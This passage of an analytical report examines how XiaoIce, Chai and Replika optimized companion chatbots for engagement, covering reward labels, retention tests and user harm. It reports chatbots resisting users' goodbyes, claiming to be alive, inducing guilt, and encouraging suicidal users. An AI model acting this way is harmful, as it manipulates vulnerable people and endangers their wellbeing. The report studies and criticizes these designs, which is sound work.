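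| XiaoIce, voice | 6 hours 3 minutes | not given | – |

Zhou and colleagues cite these records as evidence that XiaoIce is achieving its goal of long-term relationships, and Shum and colleagues say the long text sessions show its value in people's daily lives. But a single session can't show that a relationship lasted. The XiaoIce session averaged one turn every 15 seconds for more than a day, so the user can hardly have slept.

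The team evidently saw the problem too. Right after reporting the records, Zhou and colleagues write that they set a 30-minute timeout on each session to make users take small breaks for their health. They don't say when they introduced it, how long a break lasts or whether users can start again at once. The rule can't have applied to the record session, because it would have split it into about 60 sessions of 120 turns. Splitting long sessions would have lowered CPS, so here the team was willing to act against its own measure. The drop would have been small, since at the record pace an average session of 23 turns takes only about six minutes.

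Under a second rule, if a user tries to start a long conversation at two in the morning, XiaoIce "can suggest" going to bed and returning to the app the next day. Zhou and colleagues give no figures on how often it did so or whether people listened. But XiaoIce also had features for people who were awake at night, including a group of skills called the Bed Time series. Zhou and colleagues write that the Counting Sheep skill had become "an intimate midnight companion for thousands of users".

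Another skill, Comforting Me for 33 Days, started when the software detected extreme unhappiness in a message. It had run in more than 50 million sessions. Zhou and colleagues list it among the skills for deep engagement, which are meant to improve long-term engagement by meeting emotional and intellectual needs. They don't report whether people felt better after the 33 days. A month of daily encouragement could help someone getting over a breakup. It also gives a very unhappy person a reason to keep opening the app, which the team counted as engagement whether or not the person recovered.

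### The authors' warning about addiction

In their discussion of ethics, Zhou and colleagues write that XiaoIce has a "perfect" personality that nobody could find in a real human. They warn that this may give users unrealistic expectations, and that users might become addicted after chatting for a very long time. The team chose the traits behind this warning when it designed the persona. XiaoIce is always sympathetic, always available and never tired, which makes it easier company than any person.

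The paper's general principle is that users should stay in control unless the software detects that they may harm themselves or others. A user who withdraws from the world and talks only to XiaoIce is a difficult case for this principle. Zhou and colleagues raise it as a question, and their only concrete response is the forced break. But people can be isolated without having long sessions. The man with 71 sessions may or may not have been isolated, and his chats were too short to reach the half-hour limit.

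To prevent false expectations, they propose that XiaoIce should never leave people confused about whether they are talking to a machine, should explain what it can and cannot do, and should help users connect with other people. XiaoIce did not always follow the first proposal, since it responded to the man's direct question by inviting him to keep chatting. They also cite Apple's guidelines for Siri, under which an artificial being should not let a user believe it is human, even by omission.

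Knowing that XiaoIce is a bot may also not protect users much. In a conversation that both papers print, and that Shum and colleagues date to half past midnight on 13 July 2016, a woman tells XiaoIce that she knows it is a bot but is still glad it is there. She first writes that she is exhausted from waiting for a late train, and says good night. XiaoIce answers "But I am not sleepy yet", and she admits that she isn't either.

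If she had left then, the session would have counted as one turn. Instead it ran to 34 turns in 31 minutes. XiaoIce suggested sleep in its next reply, but she tried several more times to end the chat before she succeeded. When she wrote that this time she really meant good night, it replied that it was almost time to say good morning. When she said it might be time for bed, it asked about something else she had just said. Later it told her that being cared for is addictive. In another published chat, XiaoIce tells a user who says she is going to sleep that it is too cold to sleep.

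None of this proves that anyone designed XiaoIce to hold people back. Its engine drew many replies from stored conversations, and a friend who wanted to keep talking might well say "I'm not sleepy yet". But its builders did not treat such replies as errors, as researchers who later audited companion apps' responses to goodbyes tended to do. Zhou and colleagues present the woman's conversation as an example of human-like empathy that helped her regain her confidence and move on from a breakup. Shum and colleagues say she felt much better by the end. She may have, since she thanked and complimented XiaoIce and opened up about love. Shortly before her last good night, however, she sighed that humans sometimes don't measure up to a robot like XiaoIce (the published English translation is less clear than the Chinese). A company could take that as a compliment, but a person who had begun to prefer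 the chatbot to people might say the same thing.

### What users and reporters described

Accounts from outside the research team support the claim that people grew attached. In the Hong Kong Free Press, Chen (2021) describes Melissa, a 26-year-old who used a virtual boyfriend built on XiaoIce to relieve the isolation of city life. She said that unloading her troubles relieved a lot of pressure and that the replies were comforting. She considered therapy expensive and not necessarily effective, so the chatbot was partly a substitute for it.

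Spencer (2018), in *Much more than a chatbot*, reports that XiaoIce received love letters and gifts, and that a group of fans invited it to dinner and ordered an extra meal in case it came. The account is Microsoft's own publicity, and the fans may have been enjoying a joke. Spencer adds that users know XiaoIce isn't real, though the line between fact and fantasy sometimes blurs.

Digital Trends' *Microsoft's so-called 'girlfriend' chatbot woos Chinese users*, which relies on *New York Times* reporting from XiaoIce's second year, mentions people who turned to XiaoIce after heartbreak or losing a job. It reports that people used the chatbot more than 60 times a month. If "times" means sessions, that is about the pace the man in the published example reached in his last two weeks, so his use was not unusual. If it means messages, the monthly total is only a few sessions of average length.

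These accounts establish attachment, and in Melissa's case relief, but not dependence.

### From spin-off to shutdown

Microsoft moved XiaoIce into an independent Chinese company in July 2020. Caixin reported that Harry Shum, listed as Heung-Yeung Shum in the two papers, became chairman and that Di Li ran daily operations. The new company kept 50 to 60 staff in China and 10 in Japan, while 130 to 140 people were expected to lose their jobs. According to Synced's *Popular Microsoft Chatbot XiaoIce Gains Independence as a New Company* (2020), Microsoft licensed the technology to the company and kept an investment in it. XiaoIce had 660 million claimed users but still had to find enough people who would pay. One investor told Caixin that the company would be valued at about $700 million, but was hesitant to invest because of doubts about the business model.

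Virtual partners were one of its attempts. By 2021, users could create a girlfriend or boyfriend on WeChat and talk to it by text or voice. SoyaCincau (2021) reports that users earned points by interacting with the partner, and that these points unlocked features such as a selfie together or a virtual holiday. Users never saw CPS, which was a figure for engineers, but points gave them a reason to keep talking even when they had nothing to say.

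The company's later companion app, X Eva, closed in 2025. A Chinese newspaper report collected in OECD's *AI Companion Apps Face Regulatory Crackdown and User Backlash in China* (2025) says the company announced that all services would end on 30 November, citing a change in business strategy. Around the same time, another Chinese app, Xingye, removed large numbers of characters for breaking its rules. The report describes users distressed by what it calls a collective breakup, because they had spent time and money raising a partner they saw as a living person. X Eva closed before China's July 2026 rules, which Sixth Tone reports ban services that induce emotional dependence.

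Li had already left. In *李笛独家对话* (2026), an interview with the Chinese news site ifeng, he says Shum, whom the article calls the de facto controlling shareholder, would not let the team train large language models in China in 2023. A small group in Japan built some with computing power borrowed from Microsoft, but the Chinese products missed the boom. Li says he lost his position, in 2024 according to the article, while investigating corruption inside the company. This is his side of a dispute over control, but his explanation of XiaoIce's decline fits the timing, since by then newer companion apps could run on models that made conversation from stored replies seem dated.

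Li founded another company, Nextie, in late 2025, and its first product entered testing on 17 September 2026. He now rejects chatbots that exist only for companionship, arguing that a virtual boyfriend made just to chat is too small a use for emotional intelligence, which he thinks should be part of everything an AI system does. Unlike XiaoIce, which was designed to be sympathetic, the new product contains several agents that can lose their temper, refuse a request and vote one another out, though always supposedly for the user's own good.

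Li has also changed his mind about how to measure success. He calls daily active users and recurring revenue worthless as measures for products built on large models, and wants companies to track the ratio of computing cost to revenue. XiaoIce's team had treated every extra turn of conversation as a gain. By Li's new measure, an extra turn that nobody pays for is a loss, so a company would have a reason to end idle conversations. It would have no such reason if the user paid for each message or bought features for a virtual partner, even if that user badly wanted to stop.

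## Chai: a reward model trained on whether users keep talking

XiaoIce's engineers used conversation length to judge the features they had built, while Chai used data on whether users kept talking to train the software that picked each reply. William Beauchamp and his sister started building the app in Cambridge, England, in 2020, according to a Chai press release (2026). Both worked on the 2023 preprint in which Irvine and colleagues explain the method.

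Chai's users write its characters, which may be friends, mentors or figures from fiction. The same language model plays all of them, so a change to how its replies are chosen affects every character. The Canadian writer Sheila Heti, who published her chats with several bots in 2022, found that Chai's default character, Eliza, was "primarily interested in sex," like most of the others on the site (quoted in *Chai AI*, the company's Wikipedia article). Chai says it launched its reward model in March 2023, after Heti published her chats, so the reward model probably didn't make Eliza that way.

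A company that wants a reward model usually pays people to rank tens of thousands of replies. Irvine and colleagues considered this slow and expensive, and doubted that annotators could tell which replies would engage someone else. They took the labels from users' behavior instead.

### Three labels for every reply

The training data consisted of 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a reply from the chatbot. A conversation with ten replies appeared ten times, cut off after a different reply each time. Each entry recorded how many messages the user sent afterwards, whether the user asked for another version of the reply, and how many stars the user gave it, if any.

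The first label marks whether the conversation continued. In a conversation of N turns, with a cut-off K, reply number i gets the label

yᵢ = 1 if i ≤ N − K, and yᵢ = 0 if i > N − K.

The first label marks a reply as engaging if the user sent at least K more messages after it. The preprint's formula puts one reply in both groups by mistake, so this definition follows the explanation in its text. The second label is 1 unless the user regenerated the reply. The third, which exists only for rated replies, is 1 if the reply received at least a chosen number of stars.

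Suppose that Tom, waiting for a bus, joins a pirate ship as its cook. The captain, played by the chatbot, sends him five replies.

| The captain's reply | What Tom does | Continues, K = 1 | Continues, K = 2 | No retry | Continues (K = 2) and no retry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Asks what he can do on board | Answers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Calls him a gunner, though he said he was a cook | Asks for another version, then plays on | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
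| 3. Describes a storm | Gives four stars and answers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4. Remarks that the sea is calm again | Writes "ok" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5. Asks what is for supper | Closes the app because the bus has come | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The continuation label doesn't reflect the captain's mistake in reply 2, because Tom kept playing. It also counts against reply 5, even though Tom stopped because a bus arrived. Interruptions like this matter little across millions of conversations, because they happen after both good and bad replies.

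Some endings are not random, though. In October 2022, people who didn't pay could send at most 70 messages a day, and so many used all 70 in one conversation that there is a spike at 70 in conversation lengths. The last reply before the limit gets a 0 even if the user wanted to continue. Irvine and colleagues don't mention correcting for this.

Farewells are a bigger problem. When a user says good night and the character says good night back, the conversation normally ends, so the polite reply gets a 0. If the character asks another question instead, some users will answer, and the question gets a 1. XiaoIce's "But I am not sleepy yet" would have earned a 1 this way. The continuation label never rewarded a reply for letting the user leave. The reward model's input includes the user's latest messages, so it could still learn to score replies to goodbyes differently. Irvine and colleagues publish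 no examples of the replies it scored highly, and it isn't known whether it learned to do this.

### Choosing among four drafts

With these labels, the team trained a reward model to estimate the probability that a new reply would get a 1. They built it from GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model, by adding a layer that turns GPT-2's internal representation of the conversation into a single score. The smallest version has 124 million parameters, about a fiftieth as many as the chatbot, so running it several times per message takes little compute.

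Chai used the reward model for best-of-N selection, normally with four drafts. The drafts differ because the chatbot picks each word partly at random. In the conversation with Tom, a good reward model might have led Chai to reject the draft that called him a gunner and send one that correctly described him as a cook. But the description of the storm could be no better than the best of the four the chatbot had written.

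### What made conversations longer

The continuation label raised mean conversation length (MCL) the most. MCL is the measure Chai used in its twelve-hour tests. The gains below are relative to the same chatbot without a reward model.

| Training label | Replies in training data | Change in MCL |
|---|---|---|
| User continues | 12 million | +50.9% ± 1.7 |
| User does not retry | 12 million | +20.6% ± 1.5 |
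| User does not retry | 6 million | +16.0% ± 1.5 |
| User does not retry | 3 million | +9.0% ± 1.4 |
| User does not retry | 1.5 million | +8.6% ± 1.4 |

Irvine and colleagues weren't surprised by the gap, since a label for continued conversation is closer to what MCL measures. The comparison shows that the reward model learned its task, but not which label makes a better chatbot, because the test favors one of them.

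Star ratings worked less well. Users gave 84.3% of rated replies the full four stars, so a model could learn little from a four-star rating. A reward model trained to predict four stars raised MCL by only 1.2%, within the margin of error. A model trained to predict at least two stars raised it by 8.7%, and one trained to predict at least three raised it by 9.8%. Irvine and colleagues conclude that avoiding bad replies matters more than finding excellent ones.

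More data helped more than a larger reward model did. Using ten times as many training examples added about 11.4 percentage points to the gain in MCL, compared with about 5 for ten times as many parameters. The two largest reward models, with 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters, did equally well. A company with many users therefore has an advantage that a competitor can't easily buy, because every conversation adds to its data.

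Drafting eight replies instead of four also raised MCL by 6.9%, and drafting sixteen raised it by 13.6%, but each doubling doubled the cost of writing replies. When the team deliberately delayed replies, MCL fell by 3.0% with a one-second delay and by 6.1% with a two-second delay. The two-second loss was nearly as large as the gain from four extra drafts, and the team stayed with four drafts.

The reward model also lengthened conversations with a chatbot it had not been built for. Pygmalion, a differently tuned version of GPT-J, had conversations 16.4% longer than Chai's own version when neither used a reward model. Compared with that same Chai baseline, adding the reward model made conversations 36.9% longer for Chai's version and 54.3% longer for Pygmalion. The gains from switching to Pygmalion and from adding the reward model roughly added up.

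All these figures leave out the longest conversations. On 25 October 2022, the app hosted 531,044 conversations. Half had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2% had more than 500 and 0.1% had more than 5,000. These long conversations would add at least ten messages to an overall average, so a few extreme users could determine the result of an A/B test. To avoid this, Irvine and colleagues computed MCL only from conversations of up to 100 messages.

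Excluding long conversations is a sensible fix for a noisy average, but it means MCL could fall when a conversation gets longer. If a new version of the chatbot stretched a 90-message conversation to 110, for example, that conversation would drop out of the calculation. The published gains also provide no information about the people who talked the most.

### Why a one-turn reward lengthens whole conversations

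With K = 1, the reward model predicts only whether the user will answer the next reply. Conversations still grew longer by half, and a simple model shows why.

Suppose that the user sends a first message and then answers each reply with the same probability p. Let L be the expected number of turns. The first turn is certain. With probability p there is another, and from there the user's prospects are the same as at the start. So

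L = 1 + pL, which gives L = 1 / (1 − p).

If p is 0.950, the average conversation lasts 20 turns. If p rises to 0.971, it lasts 34. An increase of two percentage points is too small for anyone to notice in a single reply, but it makes the conversation about 70% longer because it applies at every turn.

This is easier to see from the chance of leaving, 1 − p, which falls from 5% to 2.9%. Halving that chance doubles the length of the conversation. In this model, the 50.9% gain from continuation labels means the chance of leaving after each reply fell by about a third.

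Best-of-N selection can produce such a change with drafts the chatbot already writes. Suppose that half its drafts would keep the user with probability 0.93 and half with 0.97. If the app sends one at random, p averages 0.95 and conversations last 20 turns. If the chatbot writes four drafts and the reward model always picks a stronger one when there is one, the user gets a weak reply only when all four are weak, which happens once in 16 times. Then p rises to 0.9675 and conversations last 31 turns. Eight drafts would add only about two more turns, because four drafts nearly always include a strong one.

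Real conversations don't follow the model closely. With p fixed at 0.95, about three conversations in a million would pass 250 turns (500 messages counting both sides), but at Chai 1.2% did. Some people must be much less likely to leave than others, or become less likely to leave the longer they stay.

Heavy users are affected most. If a reward model cuts everyone's chance of leaving after each reply by a third, a person who usually stays for 10 turns will stay for 15, while a person who usually stays for 200 will stay for 300. The same improvement adds 20 times as many turns for the heavy user. Chai's published mean conversation length (MCL) would not reflect the heavy user's increase, since it leaves out conversations of that length.

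The model also assumes that a reply affects only the next decision. A cliffhanger breaks this assumption, because it makes the user write back now but may lead to disappointment later. Suppose that a cliffhanger keeps the user with probability 0.97, after which p is 0.95 for the rest of the conversation. A calmer reply keeps the user with probability 0.94, but it sets up a better story in which p is 0.96. The expected number of further turns is:

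- cliffhanger: 0.97 × 1 / (1 − 0.95) = 19.4
- calmer reply: 0.94 × 1 / (1 − 0.96) = 23.5

A one-turn reward selects the cliffhanger, while a multi-turn objective, such as the CPS that XiaoIce's team wanted to maximize, selects the calmer reply. Chai could move slightly toward a multi-turn objective by raising K, so that each label covers more of the conversation that follows. Irvine and colleagues tried values of 1, 2, 4 and 8, and found that 2 worked better than 1 but higher values didn't help. This may be because a label that covers more of the conversation depends more on the user's plans and on later replies.

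### The thirty-day test

Chai randomly assigned new users to four versions of the chatbot for thirty days to see whether they came back. One version had no reward model. The others had small reward models trained to predict that the user would continue, that the user would not retry, or both. The table gives the changes relative to the version without a reward model.

| Reward target | MCL | Retry rate | Day-30 retention |
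|---|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% ± 4.4 |
| User does not retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% ± 4.5 |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% ± 4.5 |

The retention percentages are relative. If 100 of every 1,000 new users were still active on day 30 without a reward model, about 112 would be active with the continuation target, 125 with the no-retry target and 130 with both. Irvine and colleagues don't publish the actual rate without a reward model. The advantage of all three versions grew over the month, so a test of only a few days would have underestimated it.

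Conversation length was a poor proxy for how much users wanted to return. Every version that lengthened conversations also improved retention, but the version with the longest conversations improved it the least.

Chai normally gave a new reward model a thirty-day test only if it beat the previous best on MCL in the short test. Under that rule, only the continuation target would have qualified for the longer test, although the other two did better at what the company ultimately wanted.

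If the margins of error are standard errors, the 12.6-point gap between the continuation and no-retry targets is about twice its uncertainty, so it is probably real. The gap between the no-retry and combined targets is small enough to be due to chance.

It is also unclear why the no-retry target worked so well. All three versions cut the retry rate by about the same amount, and the continuation target cut it slightly more than the no-retry target did, so a drop in annoying replies doesn't easily explain the result. Perhaps the no-retry model removed different kinds of bad replies, such as those in which the chatbot forgot who the user was. Users might tolerate such replies at the time but remember them the next day, though the published data can't confirm this.

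### An unfinished preprint

Irvine and colleagues released the preprint before they had finished it. They left the letter X where several numbers should be, including the benefit of K = 2 and the margin of error for sixteen drafts. One sentence about the reward model's input breaks off halfway, one table appears twice, and the text still contains a note to add a line explaining one of the results.

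The abstract's headline figure, an increase in MCL of up to 70%, is also hard to trace, because the largest gain in any table is 50.9%. Compounding that with the 13.6% gain from sixteen drafts would give 71%, but the team doesn't report a test that combined the two. According to the abstract, the 70% gain "translates to" a gain in retention of more than 30%. But in the thirty-day test, the version that raised retention by 30.3% lengthened conversations by 16.8%. The abstract's two figures come from different experiments, and pairing them suggests a much clearer link between conversation length and retention than the team found.

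None of this undermines the thirty-day comparison, which the team reports in full except for the starting rate. They also released the conversations and labels, so other researchers could retrain the reward models. Only Chai can repeat the live tests.

### From choosing replies to training the chatbot

Chai soon began training the chatbot itself as well as selecting among its drafts. According to Chai's timeline of its models, the company introduced the reward model with four drafts in March 2023. In May, it used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which changes the chatbot's own weights, "to decrease the probability a chat session ends" (1 − p in the formula above). In June, it introduced a larger reward model, trained on 100 million signals to reduce retries and lengthen sessions, and in December it increased the number of drafts to eight.

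In March 2024, Chai adopted direct preference optimization, which trains the chatbot on pairs of replies to make the preferred one more likely, without using a reward model. The company reports that this raised engagement by 20%. A year later it moved to group relative policy optimization, in which the chatbot writes several replies to the same message and training favors those that score above the group's average. It reports a further 15% gain from this change. Chai gives no sample sizes or margins of error for either gain, and "engagement" may not mean the same thing each time.

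*Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the company's methods in more detail. Users talked to a chatbot that randomly chose one of three models, with 6 to 13 billion parameters each, to write each reply. Each model received the whole conversation, so the other models' earlier replies influenced what it wrote. Over thirty days, the blend kept users more engaged than any of the three models alone, and did better than OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which was many times larger.

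That comparison favored the blend because its three models used a reward model trained on Chai's users to pick their replies, while Lu and colleagues don't mention one for GPT-3.5. They give each group's size as 5,000 in one place and at least 10,000 in another.

Lu and colleagues' measure of engagement was better than MCL, though. They divided the number of people in a group who were active at a given time by the number who had started, so people who left counted as zeros. But it still measured only use. They called this measure their main objective and wrote that retention, the industry's usual measure, might not match what they were interested in.

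By November 2025, Chai's stated aim for its next generation of models was to increase "user revenue and screentime". In December it deployed two 235-billion-parameter models and reported that revenue and screentime had each risen by 25%. According to a June 2026 press release, reproduced in *Chai Research*, a profile on the jobs site Simplify, a newer training algorithm raised day-30 retention by 4%.

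### How large Chai has become

Chai reported annualized revenue of $70 million in March 2026 and more than $100 million in July, with a staff of about 15. Simplify's profile of the company, which draws on company posts, lists more than a million daily users and more than 10 million users over twelve months.

The company also claims to serve about a billion messages a day. With a million daily users, that would be a thousand messages each. Either Chai has well over a million daily users, or the billion includes drafts that nobody sees.

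In 2025, Chai cited data from the analytics firm Sensor Tower to boast that its users spent 196% more time in the app than ChatGPT's users and opened 30% more sessions. By these figures, Chai's average session was more than twice as long. Shum and colleagues' estimates suggest that a short session with an assistant is often a success, so the comparison mostly shows that the two products do different things.

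### The death of a Belgian user

In late March 2023, the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported that a father of two young children, in his thirties, had died by suicide after six weeks of conversations with Chai's Eliza. His widow spoke to the paper anonymously and gave it his chat logs. According to The Markup's *In AI We Don't Trust* (2023), he talked to Eliza more and more and came to believe that it could solve the climate crisis. When he expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot encouraged him.

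Journalists who tested the technology found the same danger in other conversations. Vice's *'He Would Still Be Here'* (2023) reports that the app gave a reporter harmful information about suicide with very little prompting. The newspaper De Standaard concluded from its own test that the technology could encourage suicide, according to an English summary posted as *Chatbot convinces Belgian to commit suicide*.

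It is much harder to establish what caused the death. Belga News Agency's *'We will live as one in heaven'* reports that his widow told La Libre she was convinced he would still be alive without Eliza. She knew him and had read the logs, but nobody can observe what would have happened without the chatbot. He had also been deeply anxious about the climate for about two years, according to The Brussels Times' *Belgian man commits suicide following exchanges with ChatGPT*. (The chatbot ran on GPT-J, not ChatGPT.) Belgian authorities opened an investigation in July 2024, according to Chai's Wikipedia article.

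The case also doesn't show that training for engagement made Eliza dangerous. The conversations happened before Chai trained the chatbot's weights to prolong sessions, and perhaps before the reward model reached most users. A language model tuned on fiction may continue a user's dark story even if it was never rewarded for doing so.

The case does show how little Chai's measures could detect. A user who returns for six weeks and talks more each week raises MCL and counts as retained on day 30. If he never regenerates a reply, the continuation and retry labels mark only the last reply or two of each conversation as negative, as they would for a contented user. Protecting such a person requires a separate system that checks for signs of danger and can override the reward.

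### Safety measures since 2023

*The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework* (2023) covers harmful content, software reliability, and records that let staff trace what happened. In February, Chai (2026) described a classifier that scans live conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm so that the company can intervene. The chatbot is then supposed to respond with compassion and point the user to helplines, professionals or trusted friends. A month later, Chai (2026) announced that the app was restricted to adults worldwide, with stronger age checks in Australia. Chai gave no figures for how often the classifier misses someone in danger.

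Pressure from regulators led Chai to stop offering free chat in Australia and require a subscription. The country's online safety regulator, eSafety, had sent formal notices to Chai and three other companion services in October 2025, asking how they protected children. eSafety welcomed the change, and the paywall probably keeps out many children who can't pay. But it may increase heavy use among adults, because in 2022, at least, the 70-message limit applied only to people who didn't pay.

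In July 2026, Chai said that Apple was reviewing the app and that Beauchamp believed the new version was its safest yet. The team had worked from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. on a Saturday to finish a new safety system. According to Simplify's profile, which gives no source, the iPhone app has since disappeared from the App Store. PiunikaWeb's *Chai AI no longer available on Android and iOS* (2023) reported an earlier disappearance, from both Apple's and Google's stores, in October 2023.

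Beauchamp says the safety system is meant to delight customers while protecting their long-term wellbeing. Chai's timeline lists improvements in engagement, retention, daily users, screen time and revenue. The company has published no comparable test of whether a new model leaves people better off, although it could run one by giving the same random groups a short questionnaire on day 30.

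## Replika: a companion designed for attachment

Chai inferred what its users wanted mostly from whether they kept typing. Replika, a companion app that the San Francisco company Luka launched in 2017, also let users vote on its replies. Chai's users can move between many characters, but a Replika user usually has one companion, gives it a name and may talk to it for years.

Luka's first chatbot recommended restaurants. The company then tried bots with a personality, including one named Roman. According to *KI-Companion-Apps 2026*, founder Eugenia Kuyda had built a chatbot from the messages of her dead friend Roman Mazurenko. In New York Magazine's *The man of your dreams*, Kuyda says the Replika team wanted to build *Her*, referring to the 2013 film in which a man falls in love with an AI assistant. *Too human and not human enough* (Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues, 2022) quotes an app-store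 description that promised "an actual emotional connection" with a chatbot that "genuinely cares about you".

### Votes on replies, and features with less evidence

*Building an Emotional conversation with Deep Learning*, an undated Replika slide deck, describes the system as it was when the app had 1.4 million sign-ups. Like XiaoIce, Replika combined hand-written scripts with several models. One model ranked stored replies, another composed new ones, and classifiers labeled the user's emotions. The engineers trained models on 50 million exchanges from Twitter.

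The ranking model turned the user's message and each possible reply into lists of numbers and computed how similar they were, s. Its training rule, a triplet ranking loss, compares two replies to a message m: the one a person really gave (r⁺) and a wrong one (r⁻). In its usual form, the rule is

loss = max(0, δ − s(m, r⁺) + s(m, r⁻)).

Training lowers the loss, which reaches zero once the real reply scores higher than the wrong one by the margin δ. Early versions tended to echo the user. They might answer "I miss my dog" with "I miss my dog so much", because a reply so similar to the message scored as an excellent match. The engineers removed the echoes by using the user's own message as the wrong reply during training.

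The deck also lists conversation logs with users' likes and dislikes among the company's datasets. The team used these votes and A/B tests to judge new models on live users. For example, quality as measured by users' reactions rose by 10% when the ranking model began to take the recent conversation into account. The slides list overall quality as 85% "by users' likes", presumably the share of positive votes.

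Users may like a kind "good night" even though it ends the conversation, so likes can capture something that Chai's continuation label missed. But votes are scarce. Each day, Replika collected thousands of them while its servers handled about 30 million requests, though one message could need several. A like also records only what pleased the user at that moment, so a chatbot trained on likes may learn to agree with people when it shouldn't.

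Replika now runs on large language models along with scripts, and users can still vote on its messages. On its help pages, Replika advises users to give a confusing message a thumbs up or down, explaining that these reactions help guide later replies. There is therefore good evidence that user behavior has shaped what the chatbot says.

There is less evidence about the features around the conversation. *Replika AI Companion*, a product listing from 2026, mentions check-in messages that the chatbot sends unprompted and says that subscribers get "full memory". The app also had levels, and *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) quotes a user who was already at level 4 on the second day. The slide deck lists retention and engagement among the company's product metrics, so the team probably checked whether these features brought people back. This is an inference, because the deck only describes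 A/B tests of models.

*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that Luka let subscribers choose a friend, partner, spouse, sibling or mentor, and charged $19.99 a month, $69.96 a year or $299.99 for life. Roughly half of all users had a romantic relationship with their companion. Because the price is flat, longer conversations bring in no extra money, so Luka profits from a bond strong enough to make people subscribe and renew. One Reddit user, who described themselves as depressed and lonely, wrote that they had become so attached that they paid for the subscription as a "support system".

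Other users thought the affection was a sales technique. One reviewer in *AI-induced sexual harassment* complained that the chatbot tried to sell a $110 subscription to view its nudes without any greeting first. Such reviews show how users perceived the offer, but not whether Luka tuned the chatbot to flirt because flirting sold subscriptions.

### A chatbot that seems to need its user

Replika's users often described a persona that asked for support as well as giving it. It said it was lonely and had missed them, and it told stories about its health, family and past relationships.

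Suppose Nadia wants to cut her chats from two hours an evening to half an hour. If her chatbot only comforts her, she can weigh the lost comfort against the extra sleep. If it has also told her how lonely it gets, cutting down seems to hurt someone, so she may keep talking even on evenings when she gets nothing out of it. Feeling better or making new friends will reduce her need for comfort but not the chatbot's supposed loneliness.

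A persona with needs also appeals to users because people like to feel useful. One user wrote that they and their Replika helped each other "get through the day". Laestadius and colleagues think this apparent exchange made the support feel more valuable.

The chatbot has no needs, and most users seem to know this, but they respond to it anyway, as users did with XiaoIce. One user said that "she's not real" and that they "really" loved each other. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025) found that people who used Replika and ChatGPT also formed deep attachments while denying that the chatbots had "real" human qualities. Monti et al. (2026) consider the arrangement dehumanizing because Replika invites or demands emotional attention and cannot return it.

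Replika sometimes claimed to be "real" and "alive", or answered "I might be" when users asked if it was sentient. On its help pages, the company attributes such claims to training the chatbot to reply realistically. That plausibly explains single messages, but the company also advertised the chatbot as having an inner life. A 2022 Instagram ad showed a Replika texting its user a selfie and saying it would dream about them.

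### What 500 Reddit users wrote

Laestadius and colleagues studied how this affected people who were already struggling. They searched the Reddit forum r/Replika for words such as "depression", "lonely" and "suicidal", then removed posts unrelated to mental health. This left 582 posts from 500 usernames, written between June 2017 and April 2021.

They used grounded theory, which means they built their categories from the material instead of testing an existing hypothesis. They first labeled each event in 90 posts, then turned these labels into more general codes, which they applied to every post. Three of them discussed the coding each week and settled disagreements.

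Emotional dependence was the category that best fitted the material. The researchers define it as an excessive attachment that makes people want to continue the relationship even though it distresses them. It resembled dependence on a partner more than dependence on social media in that users put themselves in the chatbot's place and weighed its needs against their own, which the researchers call role-taking. One user felt guilty about not talking to Replika enough and imagined her sitting by her phone. Another felt "extreme guilt" for having "raised" a depressed Replika by being negative, but couldn't delete it because it was their best friend. A third deleted theirs after it "began to cry" at the news that it would be deleted, then asked the forum how to cope with the guilt.

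Some chatbots said they wanted to kill themselves, and users tried to help. Others failed users who were in danger. When one person asked whether it would be good if they killed themselves, Replika answered "it would, yes". A casual user might quit after such a message, but people who relied on Replika often had nobody else to turn to, and several stayed, hoping the caring companion would come back.

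These posts are stronger evidence of dependence than the accounts of XiaoIce's users, because some of the writers kept using Replika despite the harm. They are weak evidence of how common this is, because the search terms picked out people with mental health problems and the forum attracts users who care enough about Replika to write about it. Even in this sample, 218 posts described negative experiences and 144 described positive ones. Some described both, so at least 220 described neither. Most posts also covered only one point in time, so they can't show whether a person's dependence grew, though lonely users generally said they had been lonely before they downloaded the app.

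### The removal of erotic role-play

Until early February 2023, paying users could flirt and write sexual scenes with their companions. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, then ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. According to De Freitas and colleagues, Luka responded by strengthening its age checks and removing erotic role-play worldwide.

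Luka gave users no warning before removing erotic role-play. Companions that had always gone along with sexual advances now answered them with "let's change the subject". Some users of the free version, which had never included the feature, also found that their Replika's personality had changed. One user quoted in *AI Gossip* (2025) compared the experience to being in love with a partner who "got a damn lobotomy". Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, Luka let everyone who had signed up before 1 February return to the earlier version, including erotic role-play.

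De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts by 3,784 users from Replika forums in January and February 2023 and used software to classify their tone. The forums had about 23 negative and 24 positive posts a day before the update, and 141 negative and 60 positive posts a day afterwards. The negative share of all posts rose from about a quarter to well over a third. There was no such rise at the same time of year in 2022, or after another Replika update in June 2023, so neither the season nor updates in general can explain it. *People Are Falling in Love With AI Chatbots*, by Landes, summarizes a separate study of Reddit posts, in which the negative share of Replika posts rose from 13% to 38% after a major model change.

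Some of the negative posts may have expressed anger at losing a paid feature rather than grief. Posts with the word "refund" rose from 3 to 321. Posts with terms from a mental health dictionary rose from 4 to 63, less than 1% of posts after the update, though people can be in distress without using such terms. To see what the sadness was about, two of the researchers read 100 posts that the software had labeled sad and found explicit sadness in 65. In 60, the writer connected it to changes in their Replika, and in 40 to having lost their Replika altogether.

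De Freitas and colleagues surveyed 120 Replika users and measured mourning separately from disappointment. They recruited the participants through Replika's official channels, with the CEO's help, and asked them to imagine that various things they used or loved would cease to exist. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants expected to be about as disappointed about losing Replika (74.9) as about losing their favorite app (75.4), but they expected to mourn Replika more than the app or any other product. The mourning scores were 64.0 for Replika, 54.7 for a favorite video-game character, 46.6 for a favorite brand and 74.8 for a pet.

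In another survey of 101 people from Replika forums, participants felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend, though not as close as to a close family member. They felt about as close to their colleagues as to brands and apps, which suggests they were more withdrawn than most people.

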